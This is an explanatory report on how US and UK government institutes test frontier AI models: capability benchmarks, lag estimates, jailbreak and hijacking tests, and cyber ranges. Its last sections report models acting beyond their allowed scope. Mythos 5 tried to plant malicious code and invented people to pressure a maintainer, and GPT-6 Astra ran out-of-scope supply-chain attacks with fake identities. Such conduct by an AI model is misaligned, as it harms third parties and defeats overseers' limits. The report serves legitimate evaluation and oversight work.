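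The centre published more about American models when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart released the results of joint pre-deployment tests, one of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. NIST's general news list up to June 2026 includes no later report of this kind.

The claim that CAISI has published more about Chinese models is therefore correct, though the centre also tests American ones, including GPT-5.5. Its reports on Chinese models also include American models for comparison. In the December 2025 report, for instance, CAISI gave scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But in the text of the Kimi K3 report, CAISI and AISI gave only an average for the leading American models on the simulated network attack, without naming them.

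Some of this imbalance has ordinary causes. The Chinese models were open-weight or about to become so, so CAISI needed no confidential agreement to test them. Developers of closed American models can insist on confidentiality in return for early access. The AI Action Plan also specifically called for reports on Chinese models.

Confidentiality explains only part of the difference. CAISI has published no separate report on OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which are also open-weight, although it used gpt-oss as a comparison in the December report. It could also publish its findings on closed American models after their release, as AISI has done.

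### The British record

AISI has published findings on named American models, including unfavourable findings such as the GPT-5.5 jailbreak. Its work also appears in developers' reports more often than CAISI's does. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found fewer because it has fewer staff. It may also have passed its findings on privately, or the developers may have left them out.

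AISI is no more separate from its government than CAISI is. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. According to Transformer, these links give AISI influence because they help its findings reach regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. Ministers could also use the links to discourage AISI from publishing awkward findings, but there is no public evidence that they have. AISI was still publishing in October 2026, when it issued technical guidance on gaps in how developers train and evaluate frontier models, according to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026).

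National interest may also make it easier for AISI to publish its findings. A bad result for OpenAI or Anthropic is less awkward for British ministers than for an American administration that wants its companies to lead the world. How AISI treats Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would be a harder test of its independence, but the AI Safety Index lists no government tester for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

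### The arguments over secrecy

Critics of the American arrangements worry that national interest, as well as deference to the industry, shapes the findings. Lutnick, whose department is supposed to promote American dominance, described the first DeepSeek report as clear proof of it. The Associated Press contrasts the arrangements with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets national standards.

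CAISI has published findings that favour Chinese models. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the centre also found DeepSeek V4 Pro more cost-efficient than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. If CAISI were willing to distort its results, it would probably have left these findings out. Bias in choosing what to publish is harder to detect, because every published figure can be accurate while the record as a whole misleads.

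Agencies have good reasons to keep some material secret. A detailed account of the attacks a model can carry out could help criminals choose a model, and some tests may draw on intelligence about real attackers. But agencies can often release a score and withhold the details, as CAISI and AISI did when they reported how far Kimi K3 got through their simulated attack without describing the individual steps. The same approach would work for many tests of American models, although even a score may be sensitive if it alerts attackers to a powerful model before companies have strengthened their defences.

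CAISI's defenders can also point to its openness about methods. In the Kimi K3 report, CAISI and AISI name a public set of hacking tasks developed at Carnegie Mellon University, state how much computation they allowed for the simulated attack, and give margins of error. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model on the public tasks and compare the results. AISI's participation also makes a slanted result less likely, although a joint report is a weaker check than two separate tests.

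These safeguards work best for Chinese open-weight models. They do little for an unreleased American model tested in secret, because outsiders cannot download it. A second government could check the result only if it had access to the model, and the US government's reported request to keep new models from British testers would have delayed that access.

### Comparing companies from a selective record

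Suppose a government tests ten models from each of two countries and finds a serious weakness in three from each. It then publishes everything about the first country's models and nothing about the second's. A reader will count three weak models from the first country and none from the second, although the two groups did equally well. More reports will not correct the error if the government keeps publishing in the same way.

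The Kimi K3 report could mislead a rater in a similar way. CAISI and AISI found that Moonshot's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive hacking. The evaluators had switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability, so the report allows a comparison of hacking ability but not of safeguards. A rater who marked Moonshot down for weak safeguards and left the American companies' marks unchanged would be penalising the only company whose safeguards were tested. The American models' strong hacking results are also hard to use in a company rating, because the text gives an average without naming the models included in it.

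Comparisons among the Chinese developers are more reliable. CAISI and AISI tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 on the same simulated attack with the same limit on computation, so a rater can compare the two results directly. Comparing one company's models over time is riskier. CAISI published a censorship result for Kimi K2 Thinking but none for Kimi K3, and a rater could mistake the missing result for an improvement by Moonshot.

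A missing government result is even harder to interpret, because outsiders often cannot tell whether the developer refused access or the government kept its finding secret.

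## How the US centre evaluates models already released

In April 2026 CAISI downloaded DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, and tested it on rented computers. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (CAISI, 2026), published on 1 May, puts the model's capabilities about eight months behind those of the leading American models. The centre got this figure by reducing results on many hundreds of tasks to one ability score per model and comparing the scores with release dates. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, describes much the same method in more detail.

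### Nine benchmarks in five areas

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It says it committed to the overall set in advance and did not choose tests based on results, which would have prevented it from quietly dropping those on which DeepSeek did well. The report cites no dated public record of that commitment, so readers have to trust CAISI's account.

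The hacking test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, has 285 difficult exercises in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. One of the software tests, SWE-Bench Verified, consists of real faults that users reported in open-source programs. In the other, PortBench, the model rewrites a small program in a different programming language, and the centre runs hidden checks on the result. The science questions in GPQA-Diamond and FrontierScience range from olympiad to doctoral level. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning, and the three mathematics sets come from competitions for high-school students.

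Seven of the nine benchmarks are public, so the centre also included two that V4 Pro should not have seen in training. The centre keeps one of them, PortBench, private, and only a few outside parties may have seen the "semi-private" questions of the other, ARC-AGI-2.

| Area | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (partly estimated) |
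| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (private) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
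| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All areas | Ability score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics and came within six points of it in science. It trailed by 33 to 39 points on hacking, PortBench and abstract reasoning. The hacking score is the least certain figure in the table, because the centre ran only some of the exercises and estimated the overall result statistically. The centre also had no second hacking benchmark to check the score against.

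Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, the private software test, and in May CAISI, which has its own interest in the result, had only promised to describe it in depth later. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored seven points below GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 34 points below it on PortBench. The gap probably widens because PortBench is harder and so separates strong models from middling ones more sharply, rather than because DeepSeek trained on the public questions. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, shows almost the same pattern, with 73% on the public test and 41% on PortBench.

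The gap does not come only from the private tests. V4 Pro's largest deficit, 39 points, is on the hacking test, which is public, so outsiders can rerun it.

### Running the model

A badly configured model scores below its ability. To avoid this, the centre used DeepSeek's recommended settings and the maximum amount of reasoning, and checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. This is a good check for a question-and-answer test but a weaker one for the hacking and software tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools and has more chances to go wrong.

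For those longer tasks, CAISI connected every model to its tools through the same simple program, part of AISI's Inspect testing software. It also gave every model the same limit of 1 million "weighted tokens" for each hacking or PortBench task and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. Text the model writes counts in full, new text it reads counts for 23%, and all text it reads, including repeats, counts for another 2%. A common limit makes the comparison fairer, but it may reduce hacking scores, as the lower token limit did in AISI's simulated attacks.

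Small choices in testing can change a score noticeably. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to format its mathematics answers. CAISI found that scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt. That drop is larger than the difference between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on any of the three mathematics sets, so an evaluator who skipped the prompt would have reported a gap that came mostly from formatting.

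In the GLM-5.2 tests, the centre switched off the filters around the American models but left every model's trained refusals in place. GLM-5.2's capability score may therefore understate how much the model helps with hacking once a user has removed its refusals.

### How item response theory produces one score

The centre's December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking listed models' test scores side by side, which does not settle which of two models is more able overall. Kimi scored 93.1% on SMT 2025 against 91.8% for GPT-5, but 40.0% against 73.5% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. It also trailed GPT-5 on CVE-Bench, another hacking test (50.5% to 65.6%), and on SWE-Bench Verified (56.2% to 63.0%). NIST called Kimi the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, a judgement that readers had to piece together from eight rows of figures.

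The centre changes its tests as models improve, so a plain average would not solve the problem. The V4 Pro chart draws on 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and some of the older models were given tests that the newer ones were not. CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that makes it possible to compare pupils who sat different exam papers by estimating each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI treats the models as pupils and the tasks as questions.

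The centre uses the simplest version of the theory, known as the one-parameter logistic model. If a model has ability θ (theta) and a task has difficulty δ (delta), the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a chance between 0 and 1. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower.

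Neither the models' abilities nor the tasks' difficulties are known at the start, so a computer searches for the values that make the actual successes and failures most likely. Tasks that most models fail get higher difficulty estimates, and a model that solves more of the same tasks than others do gets a higher ability estimate. Once many models have taken overlapping sets of tasks, the method can compare two models that did not take exactly the same tests. It can also estimate a model's result on a full test from part of it, as the centre did for V4 Pro's hacking score.

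As an invented example, suppose earlier results have fixed the difficulties of three tasks at −1 (easy), 0 (medium) and 2 (hard). Model A solves the easy and medium tasks, and model B solves only the easy one. The best estimate of a model's ability is the value at which the formula predicts as many successes as the model had. For model A, an ability of 1 gives chances of 88%, 73% and 27%, which add up to 1.88 expected successes, slightly fewer than the two it achieved. An ability of 1.24 brings the total to 2. The same method gives model B an ability of −0.64.

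| Task | Model A, ability 1.24 | Model B, ability −0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, difficulty −1 | 90% chance; solved | 59% chance; solved |
| Medium, difficulty 0 | 78% chance; solved | 35% chance; failed |
| Hard, difficulty 2 | 32% chance; failed | 7% chance; failed |
| Expected successes | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The abilities differ by 1.88, which means that model A's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are 6.6 times model B's on each of the three tasks. On the easy task, for example, A's odds are about 9.4 to 1 and B's about 1.4 to 1. The centre publishes abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which 400 points mean ten times the odds, so model A would be about 327 points ahead. Three tasks are far too few for a real estimate, since the two models would have tied if model B had also solved the medium task.

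One limit of the method is that when two models take the same tasks, their ability scores depend only on how many they solve. In the example, model A would have scored the same if it had solved the easy and hard tasks and failed the medium one. The formula assumes that every task distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones equally well. Faulty tasks that no model can solve and leaked tasks that a model solves from memory both break that assumption. A few such cases among hundreds of tasks have little effect, but widespread leaks would raise a model's ability score just as real skill would.

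In the V4 Pro report, each of the five areas had equal weight, and so did each benchmark within an area. Mathematics, with three of the nine benchmarks, therefore counted for a fifth of the result, and so did hacking and abstract reasoning, with one benchmark each. The last two were among the areas where V4 Pro did worst. Equal weighting is defensible, but item response theory does not require it. Publishing the weights lets readers argue about them, which is one advantage of the explicit statistical models that NIST recommends in its guidance document AI 800-3.

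### How the score becomes "eight months behind"

To estimate how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, the centre plots every model's score against its release date. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The centre also fits one straight line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones, and concludes that the American frontier tends to be roughly eight months ahead. In the GLM-5.2 report, a model counts as leading if it scores higher than every earlier model from its country, and the lines begin at the release of OpenAI's o1, when leading models started to reason before answering.

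A lag in months does not measure the difference in ability. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's. If American developers start improving faster, a Chinese model can stay eight months behind while the difference in ability grows.

V4 Pro's margin of error, 28 points either way, makes little difference to the lag. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the best American score rose by some 460 points in eight months, so 28 points amount to about two weeks. The choice of tasks matters far more. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics sets and on FrontierScience. A report confined to those four tests would have put V4 Pro ahead of a model released only about two months before it, roughly where DeepSeek itself placed it.

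The GLM-5.2 report has the same problem. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which makes the lag about six months. That is two months shorter than the lag for V4 Pro, but part of the apparent gain probably comes from a change in the benchmarks. Between the two reports, the centre dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest tests, and added ExploitBench, a second hacking test. On seven of the eight benchmarks that both models took, their scores were within about two points of each other. On the eighth, a hacking test, GLM-5.2 was ahead by seven points.

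The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputes the trend in the V4 Pro report. The centre's chart shows American models pulling further ahead, while the index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, shows a roughly constant gap. The Decoder suspects a political agenda, but the two organisations used different tests, which could produce this difference without any bias. The centre gave two fifths of the weight to hacking and abstract reasoning, where GPT-5.5 was far ahead. Any bias would have to lie in the choice of tests and weights, and the centre says it chose the tests beforehand.

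### A cost comparison with one American model

CAISI also compared the cost of using V4 Pro with that of an American model. It excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The two models have similar ability scores. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more.

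The report says that V4 Pro costs less than models of similar ability, but a comparison with only one model is weak evidence for that claim. The filter also relied on price per token, although a model with a higher price may need fewer tokens to finish the job. Which of these two models is cheaper also depends on the task. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input and OpenAI $0.75, but DeepSeek charged less for output and much less for input already stored by its system. A task that makes the model reread the same material many times would therefore favour DeepSeek.

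The centre measured cost only on tasks that both models solved. This keeps the comparison even but leaves out the money a buyer also spends on failed attempts. It also excluded PortBench, because the centre's method could not yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2, because the GPT-5.4 mini run had technical problems. The comparison is useful for choosing between V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, but much less useful for comparing Chinese and American models in general.

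The same caution applies to the centre's opposite finding in September 2025, that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini, so this comparison also rests on a single small OpenAI model.

### Hijacking, harmful requests and party narratives

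The V4 Pro report covers only capability and cost. The centre's other reports cover safeguards and political content, especially the September 2025 report on three older DeepSeek models.

Hijacking is an attack that makes an AI agent abandon its user's task and work for the attacker. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. NIST's summary gives the ratio without the underlying rates, which a company planning to use the model would need because the ratio could mean 60% against 5%, or 6% against 0.5%.

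The result for harmful requests is clearer because both rates are public. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, and the American models responded to 8%. NIST used the most secure of the three DeepSeek models for this comparison, so the gap cannot be explained by the choice of a less secure DeepSeek model.

The test set-up may explain some of the difference between the Chinese and American models' results. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that the centre ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights rather than through the company's online service. The centre did the same with GLM-5.2, but it tested the American models with the filters that customers encounter. CAISI acknowledges that tests through the Chinese companies' services might give different results. Its approach suits a business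 that plans to host the model itself. It is less suitable for grading the developers, because it compares all the protections around one company's model with only the trained refusals in another's.

The findings on DeepSeek do not hold for all Chinese models. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. GLM-5.2 resisted attacks adapted to each model for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as closed American ones. It refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks in developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct, so the test does not show how useful they would be to an attacker.

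According to iHLS, the September 2025 finding that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many Chinese Communist Party narratives was based on 190 questions in English and Chinese. In the report on Kimi K2 Thinking, results varied widely by language. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, about the same share as DeepSeek R1-0528, but only 7% in English and less in Spanish and Arabic. An average over several languages would not have shown what Chinese or Spanish users could expect. NIST warns that these percentages are not comparable with the September ones because the centre had since added questions.

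### Why other estimates are shorter

The UK institute, AISI, has published a lower estimate of the lag than eight months. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that AISI found GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro comparable to leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had put the gap at six to ten months. It measured only cyber skills. Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in* reports that it used both single tasks, such as finding security flaws, and long attacks that a model carries out on its own.

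When the US centre, CAISI, looked at hacking alone, it got nearly the same answer. It found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, although its overall figure for GLM-5.2 was six months. The two governments therefore disagree less than their headline figures suggest, and much of the difference arises because one figure covers only hacking and the other covers five areas.

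Even within hacking, the lag depends on what counts as success. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. On ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 was far behind on the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, which it never achieved and the best models achieved on an average of 20 tasks. In the simulated corporate attack, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, as often as GPT-5.5 had in AISI's test that spring, which would suggest a lag of about three months.

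One success in ten attempts is weak evidence, since the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. In earlier tests, the two most capable models completed the attack in six and seven attempts out of ten. NIST also gives Kimi K3's overall cyber score a wider margin of error than other models' scores because it comes from ExploitBench alone. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score differed from the 21.4% in the centre's report two weeks earlier, so a difference of two or three points between reports means little.

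A commercial test published in November 2026 found no lag in Chinese models. A Security, an Israeli company, had models search for flaws planted in web applications built for the test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The test included no Anthropic models, and each application had only 14 flaws. The results are better evidence about finding such flaws than about Chinese and American developers as a whole.

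Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has put the lag in overall ability at about four months, half the centre's figure for V4 Pro. Both combine many benchmarks into one score per model, so the difference probably comes partly from which benchmarks they use. V4 Pro did best on public questions in mathematics and science, and an index with more tests of that kind would show a shorter lag. PortBench, on which Chinese models did badly, is private, so Epoch cannot use it.

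The measured lag also depends on the date, because it shrinks when a strong Chinese model comes out and then grows until the next one. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth by mid-September, after several American releases. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reports that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came within three points of the best American model in October. A month later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported estimates that the lag was up to nine months, with Epoch putting GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch's estimate of four months and the centre's estimate of eight could therefore both have been right when published.

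There is also no agreement on how many months' lead the US would need to feel comfortable. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian accepts that evaluations consistently show Chinese models behind US ones, but nobody she asked in Washington could say how big a lead would be enough. She argues that fear of China's other supposed advantages influences policy more than benchmark results do.

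When an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, anyone can download abilities that were once available only through a company that could monitor or refuse its users. According to Dagens PS, AISI warns that such models could help attackers find and exploit software flaws before organisations have fixed them. Based on the cyber estimates of the lag, once a leading closed model appears, organisations have roughly four to seven months to find and repair the flaws it can exploit.

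## How the UK institute tests capabilities, safeguards and behaviour

AISI, the British institute, based its shorter estimate of the Chinese lag on its own hacking tests. It also measures what models know about biology and chemistry, how much work it takes to defeat their safeguards, and how they behave when left to work alone. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of such tests on more than 30 models. The report doesn't name models or developers because AISI wanted to show trends rather than rank companies. Anyone rating companies therefore has to rely mostly on AISI's posts about particular models, which name them.

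### Short hacking tasks and a 32-step attack

AISI's simplest hacking tests are short, separate exercises in skills such as cryptography or finding software flaws. The suite has 95 of them at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI defines the levels by the experience a person would need, from a technically minded beginner to a specialist with at least ten years in the field. On tasks for an apprentice with one to three years' experience, the best models succeeded less than 9% of the time in late 2023 and half the time two years later. By spring 2026 models were also doing well at the expert level, where GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%.

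A model that passes short exercises may still fail at a long attack, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must work through without human help. The 32-step attack that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 attempted takes place on a range called The Last Ones and runs from scouting a small company's network to taking it over completely. AISI's figure of 20 hours for a human expert to complete the attack is an estimate, not a measured time.

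AISI reports the average number of steps a model completes and the number of attempts that reach the end. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. In April 2026 Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, according to a summary of AISI's post, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Those three complete runs raised its average considerably, as the other seven averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6. The steps differ in difficulty, so completing 22 of the 32 does not mean a model has done two thirds of the work.

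GPT-5.5 finished two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch, but another published count is one in ten. The counts may come from different batches of runs. By July the two most capable models had finished six and seven times out of ten, and AISI needed a harder test.

### Zero Energy

AISI built several harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does valuable commercial research. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether a model can find its own route through a well-designed network where nobody has planted one. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range and the NCSC helped review its defences, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*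 (2026). The model starts on a machine connected to the network, with no login details. AISI tells it to gain control of the research division's Windows systems but gives it no hints.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reported that both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an unrelated technical fault cut short its twelfth.

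AISI had spent five months preparing the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, Help Net Security reports. Both models succeeded every time, so these times and costs are the only published results that distinguish them, and the range can't measure how much further either model's ability extends.

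Several features of the range made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. No security staff were watching. AISI had switched off one group of Windows protections because it did not work properly in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. This extra access matters most for the claim that the models broke into the network, since AISI describes the starting position as "assumed compromise", in which the attacker is already partly inside. AISI plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network.

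According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI regards the results as a minimum and thinks that better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could improve them. The models also worked without internet access, which may have held them back. AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker, which is a more pressing question for many organisations.

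Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he considered it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

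So far AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models too.

### Biology and chemistry

AISI compares models with human experts in biology and chemistry. It wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each subject. Experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook the biology experts in early 2024. By 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than the experts but still got many questions wrong.

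Answering questions is quite different from working in a laboratory, so AISI also has models write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Two AI graders mark each protocol out of ten, and a score below five means something essential is missing. AISI had some of the protocols tried in a real laboratory to check the marks. The first models to write feasible protocols appeared in late 2024.

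The evidence closest to real misuse comes from studies with volunteers. Non-experts who used a frontier model to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a 54% success rate with the model, or 2.7 times as high. AISI says that in other internal studies novices with a model's help have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, but it gives no success rates.

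### How long safeguards hold out

For a safeguard test, AISI's experts pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, as they did with GPT-5.5. By the time of the Trends Report, they had found one for every system they had tested, and the answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. AISI records how long the experts take, because a pass-or-fail result would not show which developer protects its models better.

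In its best-known comparison, AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse on two leading models released six months apart. Testers got past the earlier model's safeguards in ten minutes because a publicly known weakness still worked. The later model's safeguards took more than seven hours of expert effort to break, about 40 times as long, and the testers had to develop a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

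This is progress for the later model, but two unnamed models are not enough to establish an industry trend. AISI found large differences even between models released at about the same time. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some models, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. Safeguards against biological misuse are among the strongest, partly because developers can block such requests without losing many legitimate users. In other areas, AISI's experts often found jailbreaks much more easily, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. Safeguards on open-weight models failed quickly, and developers cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

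AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defences and which of its products get the strongest ones. More capable models were hardly better protected, as scores on a standard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack in a public competition (R² = 0.097). Safeguard results may therefore be better evidence about a company's conduct than hacking scores are, but the Trends Report names no companies, which limits its use to raters.

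The six hours that AISI needed to jailbreak GPT-5.5 were spent on its protections against cyber misuse, while the seven hours in the Trends Report concern biology, so comparing the two doesn't show that OpenAI's protections had weakened. OpenAI also gave AISI inside information, which may have saved the testers time.

The number of hours experts need to jailbreak a model is also hard to compare over time, because their tools improve. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If testers now start with such a tool, a model that takes seven hours to jailbreak is better protected than one that took seven hours in 2025. The time also measures only how long it takes to get a model to comply, not whether a beginner could use its answers.

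### The July runs that reached the live internet

During a capability test in July 2026, AISI found by accident that models had acted against real people and organisations in ten of 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report*. The test ran seven models on two cyber ranges, with real internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

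AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of its 35. These runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

AISI had opened the connection itself, so the models had not escaped from a closed environment. The institute admits that it was too slow to reconsider the risk of that connection as models improved, and that it had no system for monitoring the runs live. In some runs, faulty instructions led the model to conclude that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI says the instructions identified the networks the models could attack and named several systems as off limits. But AISI had not specifically told the models to avoid deceiving people or to leave the rest of the internet alone.

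AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of discovering the problem and paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, dated 1 October 2026, reported tighter internet controls and live monitoring, and said the institute could resume most testing. Zero Energy ran without internet access, which is much safer but may lower capability scores because it removes tools and information that a real attacker would have.

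### What GPT-6 Astra did in a simulation

In September AISI published a behaviour evaluation of GPT-6 Astra that seems to build on the July events. The evaluation took place entirely in simulation, and AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers. Astra had a security test to carry out, and AISI watched whether it would also launch supply-chain attacks on simulated targets outside the limits of that test. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker corrupts software that other people rely on.

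Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute correct security reviews. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-5.5 had a smaller set of tests, so comparing Astra with Sol is more reliable than comparing it with GPT-5.5.

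To test whether Astra had misunderstood what it was allowed to do, AISI reworded the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet. Misunderstanding can't explain some runs, in which Astra noted in its written reasoning that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not expressly forbidden.

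Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Some of these attacks might not have happened if a person had answered. The rate therefore applies to Astra working unsupervised, which is how many companies want to use such models.

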